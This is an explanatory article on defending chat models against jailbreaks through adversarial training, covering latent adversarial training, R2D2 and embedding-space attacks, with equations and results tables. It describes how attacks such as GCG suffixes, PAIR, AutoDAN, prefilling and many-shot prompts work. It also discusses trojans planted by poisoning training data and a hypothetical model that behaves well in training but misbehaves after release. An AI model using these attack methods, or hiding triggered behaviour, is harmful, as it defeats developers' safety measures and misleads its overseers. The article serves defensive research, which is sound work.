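# Latent adversarial training and refusal-direction adversarial training as defences against jailbreaks

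## What jailbreaks do and what adversarial training is

Jailbreaks are inputs that get a chat model to answer a request it would otherwise decline. Latent adversarial training defends against them by fine-tuning the model to keep refusing harmful requests while the training program disturbs its latent, or hidden, activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally. One version uses gradient descent to search for the most damaging disturbance. Another, refusal-direction adversarial training, skips the search and removes from the activations a single direction that interpretability researchers have linked to refusal.

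### How a chat model computes an answer

A chat model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Its first step replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both read it and add their result to it, an update that Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write as

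$$h^{(l)}(x_i) = h^{(l-1)}(x_i) + a^{(l)}(x_i) + m^{(l)}(x_i)$$

Here h is the vector for token i after layer l, a is what the attention part adds, and m is what the MLP adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The program draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

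Because layers only add to the stream, information stays in it until a later layer cancels it. A vector added from outside at a middle layer therefore reaches the later layers just as if an earlier layer had written it. The stream has plenty of room for such additions, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. For refusals, Yu and colleagues look mainly at the stream of the last token in the user's turn, because they think the choice between refusing and complying happens there.

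### Refusal training

A model that has only been pretrained continues any text, harmful or not. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, this training often gives a model a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

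The training loss can be quite simple. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, took over two terms from Mazeika and colleagues:

$$L_{toward} = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{request}), \qquad L_{away} = -\log\big(1 - p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})\big)$$

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Developers usually also include harmless conversations in the training, because a model can lower both terms by refusing every request.

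This training does not expose the model to attacks, and the model often learns to refuse only plainly worded requests. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained for safety. According to their automated judge, no harmful requests succeeded when asked directly, but about 17% succeeded with a suffix found by automated search, and about 28% when the attacker wrote the opening of the answer. The gap remains in newer models. In tests for their survey of the field, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B with no added defence complied with 3.67% of plain harmful prompts. On a different set of 50 requests, nine jailbreak methods succeeded against an undefended agent 34% of the time on average, and the best succeeded 76% of the time. The prompt sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large.

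### What the attacks change

The best-known automated attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the request. The attacker picks an answer they want from the model, then swaps tokens in the suffix, using gradients to guess which swaps make that answer more probable. The suffix often looks like gibberish. GCG needs access to the model's parameters and is slow. Mazeika and colleagues report that a single test case against a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Suffixes found on small open models sometimes work on larger proprietary ones.

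Other attacks change the wording around the request. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model rewrites the request, reads the target's reply and tries again until the attack works, so the attacker only needs to be able to query the target. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters a population of candidate prompts and keeps the most successful. Human templates are fixed, handwritten prompts with a slot for the request, which people have circulated.

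Prefilling and many-shot attacks manipulate the model's context. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer so that it begins by complying, and the model continues from there. This requires an interface that lets the user write into the model's turn. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with many example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then ends with the real request.

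Mia and colleagues counted 116 distinct attacks in work published up to August 2026. Training against each one in turn is impractical, and Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that no defence they tested held against every attack. However, all of these attacks can change the model's answer only by changing its activations, so a defence can work on the activations directly.

### Attack success rate

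The usual measure of an attack, and hence of a defence, is the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the attacked model's answer harmful. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big)$$

where x_i is one of N attack prompts, f(x_i) is the model's answer, y is the harmful behaviour in question, and the judge c returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

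The measured success rate of a jailbreak depends heavily on the judge, c. Early studies matched strings, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), and counted an answer as a success if it did not begin with one of a list of refusal phrases. Useless rambling passes that test. The HarmBench judge is a language model fine-tuned to check whether the answer attempts the behaviour. Malware code that does not run still counts, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safety from its competence. StrongREJECT, another widely used judge, has a language model grade the answer against a rubric. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores each.

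These choices can change a measured success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks that put the request into a low-resource language, one with little training text, scored 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions. When they sent unaltered requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the stricter judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates can shift a string-matching score by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512.

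Rankings of models depend less on the choice of judge than absolute success rates do. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword judge with a language-model judge across 79 models and 38,947 judgments. The two judges gave different success rates but ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Rankings of attacks seem less stable, since Nguyen and colleagues reversed the order of two attacks just by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. A claim that one defence has a lower attack success rate than another is therefore much stronger when the same team measured both with the same judge and number of attempts than when the two figures come from different papers.

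A low attack success rate can also be worthless. Two of the defences that Mia and colleagues tested reached 0% on harmful prompts but also refused every harmless prompt. Evaluations therefore have to report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside the attack success rate.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training on examples that an attack has altered to make the model fail. The standard formulation comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed the task as two nested problems:

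$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct answer, and L for the loss, which is high when the model does badly. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the trainer adjusts θ to make that worst-case loss small.

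The set S contains the perturbations the attacker may use. It is usually a ball containing every δ whose length, or norm, is at most some bound ε. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. If the worst loss over S is small, then no attack in S succeeds, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. This guarantee does not cover attacks outside S.

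Finding the true worst δ for a deep network is NP-hard, as *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, so researchers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an L2 bound, PGD works as follows.

1. Start with δ at zero or at a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
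3. Move δ a fixed distance α in that direction. Under an L2 bound the direction is the gradient divided by its own length, as Chan (2020) shows in his lecture notes; under L∞ it is the sign of each entry.
4. If δ has left the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside. For an L2 ball, lecture notes from the University of Waterloo give the rule: multiply δ by ε divided by its length.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, K.

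The trainer then computes the loss at the final δ and updates θ by ordinary gradient descent. Each of the K attack steps needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so the attack multiplies the compute needed for training.

Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst case. When they started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone, but acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks kept over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. These experiments all used image classifiers far smaller than a chat model.

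### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a model's activation for a harmful request is h = (1, 1), and the model refuses whenever the score w·h is positive, with weights w = (3, 4). The score is 3·1 + 4·1 = 7, so the model refuses.

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ of length 2 to h. The score changes by w·δ, so the effect depends on the direction of δ. With δ = (1.6, −1.2) the score stays at 7. With δ = (−2, 0) it falls to 1, and the model still refuses. The score falls most when δ points directly opposite to w. Since w has length 5, that is δ = −2·(3, 4)/5 = (−1.2, −1.6). The activation becomes (−0.2, −0.6), the score becomes −0.6 − 2.4 = −3, and the model complies.

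PGD reaches the same point. It starts from zero and takes steps of length 1.5. The first step gives (−0.9, −1.2) and a score of −0.5. The second gives (−1.8, −2.4), which has length 3 and exceeds the bound of 2, so projection shrinks it to (−1.2, −1.6).

The worst case for a linear score is exactly w·h − ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so no search is needed. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version for any norm. The model is safe only if w·h exceeds ε‖w‖. Here w·h is 7 and ε‖w‖ is 2 × 5 = 10, so the model is not safe. An attacker can break the refusal whenever ε is greater than 7/5 = 1.4.

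The formula also shows that training has to make the earlier layers produce a different h. Doubling w does not help, because the score and the amount the attacker can take away both double, to 14 and 20. Turning w does not help either, because even if w pointed exactly along h, the refusal would survive only perturbations shorter than h, whose length is about 1.41. If the earlier layers moved h to (2, 2), the score would be 14, the attacker could take away 10, and the model would refuse by a margin of 4.

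In this two-dimensional example, the attacker needs a perturbation almost as long as h itself, but with thousands of dimensions, small changes to each entry add up. Lecture notes from MIT show this for the L∞ bound, under which an attacker who shifts every entry by at most ε can move a linear score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of entries. Real models are not linear above h, so the exact formula does not apply and the attacker has to search for a perturbation with PGD.

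### Words, embeddings and inner layers

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but words are discrete, so they can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Developers who adversarially train a language model therefore have to choose where to apply the perturbation δ, and they have three options.

| Where the attack enters | What it alters | How the training program finds it |
|---|---|---|
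| Words | The tokens of the prompt | Trial and error over discrete tokens, with gradients as a guide |
| Embeddings | The vector that stands for each token, before the first layer | Gradient steps such as PGD |
| Inner layers | The residual stream at one or more layers | Gradient steps such as PGD, or removal of a known direction |

Sheshadri and colleagues split the model into a lower part f, which turns text into activations, and an upper part g, which turns activations into an answer. Normally the model computes g(f(x)). If α is the attack, training on inputs means training on g(f(α(x))), and latent training means training on g(α(f(x))). This scheme counts embeddings as inputs, although they are also the residual stream before any layer has written to it, so the last two rows of the table differ less than their names suggest.

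Word-level attacks are worth training on because they are the ones real users can carry out, but generating one GCG test case takes 20 minutes. Perturbing embeddings or inner activations takes far less computation because the program can follow the gradient directly. It also covers internal states that no prompt produces. This may help against attacks nobody has invented yet, but it may also waste the model's capacity on impossible threats or damage its ordinary answers.

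The bound ε is harder to justify for activations than for images. Mądry and colleagues chose S to capture which pictures look alike to people. No comparable standard exists for activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues picked their bounds by trying several values. A jailbreak prompt may well push the activations farther than ε, in which case the min-max guarantee does not cover it. Only tests with actual jailbreaks can establish how much of the protection extends to them.

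## The first latent adversarial training for language models (to March 2024)

Latent adversarial training for language models has two origins. Researchers in image and text classification had been perturbing activations and embeddings since about 2017, mostly to make their models more accurate. In 2022, researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, proposed the technique as a way to find bad behaviour that no known input brings out.

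### Perturbing inner layers and embeddings

Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, added perturbations to the inner layers of image classifiers. They wanted to improve accuracy on unseen data (regularisation) with little extra computation. To avoid computing a new attack for each image, they stored the gradient that ordinary training had already computed at each layer for one batch, then added its sign, times a small ε, to the activations of the next batch. Most images in the next batch belong to other classes, so the stored gradient tends to push them towards a wrong class. In a small test on greyscale photographs, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 39.5% to 43.3%, compared with 40.5% for training on perturbed inputs. Robustness to attacks also improved, which they treated as a by-product.

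Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) used the name "Latent Adversarial Training" in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They found that small perturbations to the inner layers of image classifiers could still fool them after adversarial training on pixels. They then fine-tuned the classifiers for a few more passes through the data on a mix of pixel attacks and attacks on one inner layer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, accuracy under a PGD attack was 53.84% after this training, 47.12% after the same amount of extra pixel-level training and 46.99% when random noise replaced the inner attack. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by about half a percentage point. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 17.52% to 22.00%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.83% to 89.86%.

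Kumari and colleagues sensibly set ε, the limit on the inner attack's perturbation, in proportion to how far adversarial images moved each layer's activations. They had no such rule for choosing the layer, and their published results come from the best layer for each dataset, which ranged from layer 2 for handwritten digits to layer 11 for CIFAR-10.

Text researchers perturbed embeddings instead. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, ran several gradient steps on the word embeddings of each training example and trained on the results. This raised the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. These gains are small, and they are in accuracy on ordinary text, not safety. *SMART* (2019) describes a related method to prevent overfitting when training data are scarce, which adds a penalty to the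 loss for how much a small perturbation changes the model's output. Researchers still use the technique as a regulariser, though *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a language-processing competition, reports that FreeLB matched the score of a method that needed less computation but multiplied the training time, so the team dropped it.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Alignment researchers worried instead that a model might behave well throughout training and badly on some rare input after release. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, illustrated this with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. In his example, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Adversarial training on inputs would expose the problem only if someone factored the number, but the factors might well be published after the model's release.

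Christiano suggested relaxing the attacker's job by letting it describe a dangerous input instead of writing one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called such descriptions pseudo-inputs and set two conditions for them. It should be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and easy for the attacker to find any on which the model behaves unacceptably. Evan Hubinger, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). His version relied on an overseer that estimates the probability of unacceptable behaviour, and on tools for inspecting the model that did not yet exist.

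Adam Jermyn made the idea much easier to implement in a June 2022 post, *Latent Adversarial Training*. A simple search program, called the Surgeon, edits the activations of the model being trained, the Agent, to maximise the loss. The trainer then updates the Agent to do well despite the edits. In the RSA case, the Surgeon only has to find the internal switch that the factors would flip, not the factors themselves.

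Without limits the Surgeon always wins, since it can make a language model output any word by shifting the last layer's activations towards that word. Jermyn therefore proposed keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of a layer's activations, and capping the size of each change. He also thought the method had to start early in training, because a model that had already learned to deceive robustly might hide the switch.

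A reader of Jermyn's post objected to the cap on how much each activation may change. Suppose the switch is one activation that is normally 0, jumps to 40 when the factors appear, and triggers bad behaviour above 20. If no activation may change by more than 10, the Surgeon can't flip the switch directly. It could try many small edits in earlier layers that add up to the same effect, but finding them might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the norm of the whole perturbation instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones. The first experiments on large language models used a limit of this kind.

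### Untargeted latent adversarial training

In March 2024, Casper, Schulze and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. The closest earlier work they knew of had perturbed attention representations in much smaller language models to improve generalisation. They credited Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for the idea. They hoped that training a model against edits to its activations would protect it from failures its developers had not foreseen, including new attacks and trojans, though they did not expect real attackers to make such edits. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants by tampering with the training data and that a particular trigger sets off.

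Their objective is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with the perturbation moved inside the model:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f and g are again the parts of the model below and above the attacked layer, θ₁ and θ₂ are their parameters, and θ is the two combined. Training searches for δ with PGD and then updates both parts, so the lower layers can learn the wider margin needed in the worked example.

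The attack is untargeted. When the model generates text, y is the good text in the training example, and the attack makes y less likely without aiming at any particular bad text. The method's main attraction is that the trainer needs no examples of the failure, whereas ordinary adversarial training usually has to produce a failure before it can fix it.

To avoid meaningless perturbations, Casper and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch. They also tried scaling the perturbation by each neuron's standard deviation, so that neurons that normally vary more could be perturbed more, but this made no clear difference.

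They chose the layer by running preliminary experiments across layers and keeping one that performed well overall. In Llama-2-7B-chat, they also tried perturbing the attention queries, keys and values, but perturbing the residual stream consistently gave better results.

### Trojans and held-out attacks

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on data they had poisoned to plant eight trojans. They then fine-tuned it further on clean data, using one of three methods: LAT, adversarial training on inputs (pixels for images, embeddings for text), or random noise in the latent layer.

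| Task | Model and attacked layer | Planted trojans | Other failures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | ResNet-50, final activations before pooling | Four inserted patches and four natural features, each tied to a wrong label | 18 kinds of attack not used in training |
| Detecting descriptions of injury | DeBERTa-v3-large, layer 3 of 24 | Eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times | Misleading passages that people wrote to fool a classifier |
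| Generating text (two datasets) | Llama-2-7B-chat, layer 4 of 32 | Eight keywords, each followed by a nonsense sentence, in 25 examples apiece | Undesirable text from the first stage |

They repeated the second stage with different values of ε and saved the model at several points in each run. They plotted each saved model's performance on clean data against its robustness, and compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers. A model is on the frontier if no other model does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The results are therefore rankings across many runs, not a single figure for how much LAT helps.

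The image results were the clearest. Every model on the frontier came from LAT, for both the 18 unfamiliar attacks and the two kinds of trojan. Adversarial training on pixels left most models less robust to the unfamiliar attacks than they were before the second stage.

In injury detection, LAT produced most of the points on the part of the frontier that best balanced clean and robust performance, but not the whole frontier. The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

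The text-generation results were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then on desirable examples only, to see how well it would forget the undesirable ones. On BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled harmless or harmful, LAT was better than embedding-space training at making the model forget harmful text while keeping harmless text. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, the methods performed almost the same, probably because the paired answers are so similar. For trojans, LAT did better on the Anthropic data and embedding-space training did better on BeaverTails, even though the trojans were the same.

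In some runs on Llama-2-7B-chat, further training on clean data entrenched the trojans, making the model more likely to produce the planted sentences. This happened with all three methods, so the adversarial search can't be the only cause. Casper and colleagues noted that Hubinger and others had reported a similar effect from adversarial training earlier in 2024.

The three methods compared did not include ordinary fine-tuning without perturbations. Random noise comes closest, and LAT did better than it, which suggests that searching for a harmful direction matters. But the experiments don't separate the effect of perturbing at all from the effect of training longer on clean data, which can weaken a trojan by itself. This limitation matters most for the text-generation results, where the ranking of the methods changed with the dataset.

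### The argument from abstraction

One reason to attack a model's activations is that there are far too many possible inputs to search. Casper and colleagues argued that most variation among inputs is irrelevant to a model's task, and that the model's layers gradually compress an input into more abstract and structured concepts. Many different triggers may lead to the same internal state, which may be easier to find than any of the triggers. Casper and colleagues also had reason to doubt that correcting a model's outputs was enough, because earlier studies had brought suppressed behaviours back by deleting some of a model's weights (pruning) or by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples.

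Casper and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their attack can reach states that no real input produces, and they counted this as a strength. But the bound also keeps the attack away from some states that real inputs do produce. If x is an ordinary input and x′ is the same input with a hidden trigger, training on x covers the trigger only if

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le \epsilon$$

Kumari and colleagues had based ε on roughly this kind of distance, measured for image attacks, but nobody can measure it for a failure that is still unknown. Jailbreaks that add tokens to a prompt complicate this further, because each added token has its own activations, which perturbing the original tokens can imitate only indirectly.

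The choice of layer also fits the argument poorly. If abstraction were the reason the method works, the best layers should be fairly deep in the model, where its concepts are most developed. The chosen layer was near the end in the image classifier, but it was layer 3 of 24 and layer 4 of 32 in the language models. When Casper and colleagues repeated the injury-detection experiment at each layer, averaging three training runs per layer, most early layers did fairly well and layer 3 did best. They had scaled the perturbation to the size of each layer's activations, so scale is unlikely to explain the pattern. Early layers may already hold useful concepts, or attacks there may work simply because they pass through many later layers. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because they measured the models' performance after training and not which concepts the perturbations disturbed.

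Choosing the layer by trial also weakens the comparison with embedding-space training, which has no layer to choose. LAT usually did better "in the optimal layer", but Casper and colleagues found it less predictable and harder to configure than adversarial training on inputs. They compared layers partly by scoring the models on the adversarial test passages. A developer guarding against unknown failures would not have such a test set and might pick a worse layer.

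Casper and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, still claiming that LAT usually improves both robustness to new attacks and performance on clean data. This claim fits the image and classification results better than the text generation results. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues later used the same method at layer 4 of Llama-2-7B-chat to study how it changes the model's internal representation of refusal (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025).

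The 2024 experiments did not include jailbreaks, but Casper and colleagues suggested that training against targeted attacks, which push a model towards specific harmful text, might defend against them. Sheshadri and colleagues built that version in July 2024, reasoning that untargeted training makes models more robust in general but does not use what developers already know about specific failures. Their method replaced untargeted training as the main form of LAT for defending against jailbreaks.

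## Adversarial training on inputs: searched suffixes and perturbed embeddings (February to May 2024)

In the first half of 2024, two other teams trained chat models to resist jailbreaks by attacking the models' inputs instead of their inner layers. Mazeika and colleagues searched for adversarial text during training. In May, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced that search with small perturbations of the token embeddings.

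### A pool of attacks that adapts to the model

Jain and colleagues had tried adversarial training on a fixed set of harmful prompts in 2023, with poor results. Mazeika and colleagues wanted the attack to adapt as the model changed, but GCG is far too slow to start from scratch for every training batch. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of attack prompts and improves a few of them at a time:

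1. Fill the pool with 180 prompts, each paired with a target, which is the opening of a harmful answer.
2. Draw eight prompts at random and run five GCG steps on each, so that the current model becomes more likely to produce the target.
3. Update the model to refuse these prompts, and train it on ordinary conversations in the same step.
4. Repeat. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

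The pool saves computation because one update changes the model only slightly, so an old attack prompt usually needs only small changes to work again. Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 updates on the base version of Mistral 7B, which took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. At eight prompts per update, the program draws each slot in the pool about 22 times, for a total of about 110 GCG steps, though many prompts are reset before they get that many.

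The update in step 3 applies the toward and away losses to the attacked prompts. The away loss directly opposes GCG's objective, and the toward loss trains the model toward one fixed refusal. A third term, the utility loss, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset.

R2D2 has no equivalent of the bound ε, because GCG can turn a prompt into any text. Mazeika and colleagues describe this kind of training as restricting what a model can output. Adversarial training on images instead makes the output change smoothly around each input.

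### Why a search over words is slow

GCG has to run the model thousands of times because tokens are discrete. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token and about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. The gradient estimates which swaps would help, but the estimate holds only for tiny changes to an embedding, and swapping a token is a large change. At each step, GCG therefore runs the model on hundreds of candidate swaps and keeps the best one.

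Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes (5 × 513) and 5 backward passes per prompt for R2D2's five GCG steps, because each step scores 512 candidates and needs one more forward pass for the gradient. A full GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. An attack on embeddings has no candidates to score, so ten steps take only 10 forward and 10 backward passes.

### Which attacks R2D2 stopped

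Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, another chat model built on Mistral 7B. These are the attack success rates on the HarmBench test requests:

| Attack | How it works | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain request | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| GCG | Suffix search on the model itself | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| GCG-Transfer | Suffixes found on other models | 60.9% | 0.0% |
| Human templates | Handwritten prompts | 66.5% | 13.7% |
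| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm starting from handwritten prompts | 75.6% | 17.2% |
| PAP | Persuasive rewording | 32.4% | 24.8% |
| Stochastic few-shot | A language model writes requests, guided by earlier successes | 63.7% | 43.1% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request repeatedly | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but explores a tree of rewrites | 67.8% | 61.9% |

R2D2 was by far the most robust model against GCG that Mazeika and colleagues tested. GCG succeeded 30.3% of the time against the next best, Llama 2 13B Chat. R2D2 also held up well against handwritten templates and AutoDAN, which are quite different from GCG, but it gave much less protection against attacks in which a language model writes fluent requests. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack. The length of the suffix seems to matter less than the kind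 of attack. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on suffixes of one length also protects against suffixes that are quadratically longer.

R2D2 complied with 15.0% of plain requests but only 6.3% of GCG prompts. The model may have learned to treat a gibberish suffix as a reason to refuse. Most of the plain requests that succeeded were contextual, meaning they came with a passage of background text. R2D2 complied with 50.6% of plain contextual requests and 1.3% of short, self-contained ones.

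The comparison with Zephyr also overstates how much R2D2 gained from the GCG search. Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but did not train it to avoid harmful answers, so part of the improvement must come from teaching the model to refuse at all. For general ability, Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with a different model, Mistral 7B Instruct, which scored 6.5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge. R2D2 scored 6.0. Xhonneux and colleagues later measured Zephyr at 7.28 and R2D2 at 5.74, which suggests a considerably larger loss of general ability.

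### Perturbing the embeddings instead

Xhonneux and colleagues kept the idea of training against a targeted attack but changed where the attack acts. Their program adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the harmful prompt and adjusts these vectors to make a harmful answer ŷ more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log f(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta^{t})\big)$$

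Here f is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and α is the step size. Each δᵢ must stay within an L2 ball of radius ε, which ranges from 5% to 30% of the average length of the model's token embeddings, depending on the model and the loss. The attack takes ten steps and adds no tokens to the prompt.

Their main method, C-AdvUL (also called CAT), combines the same three kinds of loss as R2D2. Without the weights, it minimises

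$$-\log f(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log f(y_u \mid x_u)$$

where y is the refusal ("Sorry, I can't do that"), and x_u and y_u are a harmless request and a good answer to it. The first term is the toward loss, the second is the away loss and the third is the utility loss. Training used seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

The away loss here is log f(ŷ), whereas Mazeika and colleagues used −log(1 − f(ŷ)). Xhonneux and colleagues also tried the earlier loss but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. A possible reason is that the earlier loss has less effect as the harmful answer becomes less likely. If p is the probability of that answer, the slope of −log(1 − p) with respect to log p is p/(1 − p). When p is 0.01, this is about 0.01, so the loss barely pushes p any lower. The slope of log p is always 1, so its push stays equally strong however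 small p becomes.

With this stronger push, log p can fall without limit. In early runs the away loss tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set thresholds for the toward and away losses, below which further reduction barely changes the training objective.

### Training without harmless examples

Xhonneux and colleagues also built a variant, C-AdvIPO (also called CAPO), that needs no utility dataset. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method for training a model to prefer one answer to another, and it compares the model in training, f_θ, with a frozen copy of the original model, f_0:

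$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad L = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the odds from the harmful answer to the refusal. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the refusal-to-harm odds under attack are e² ≈ 7.4 times those of the original model without an attack. Shifting the odds further raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything. The frozen copy receives only the unperturbed prompt, because training became unstable when the attack also changed the frozen copy's input.

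### Results on five models

Xhonneux and colleagues trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Because GCG is slow, they tested on only 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column comes from a separate set of 40 harmless requests.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
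| | C-AdvUL | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| | C-AdvIPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| | C-AdvUL | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| | C-AdvIPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| | C-AdvUL | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
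| | C-AdvUL | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| | C-AdvUL | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.04 | 95% |
| Zephyr + R2D2 | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

Xhonneux and colleagues label the trained Zephyr model C-AdvIPO in their results table, but their text and training settings identify it as C-AdvUL. They also give R2D2's PAIR result as 60% in the table and 40% in the text. Mazeika and colleagues' own figure was 47.8%, from a larger set of requests.

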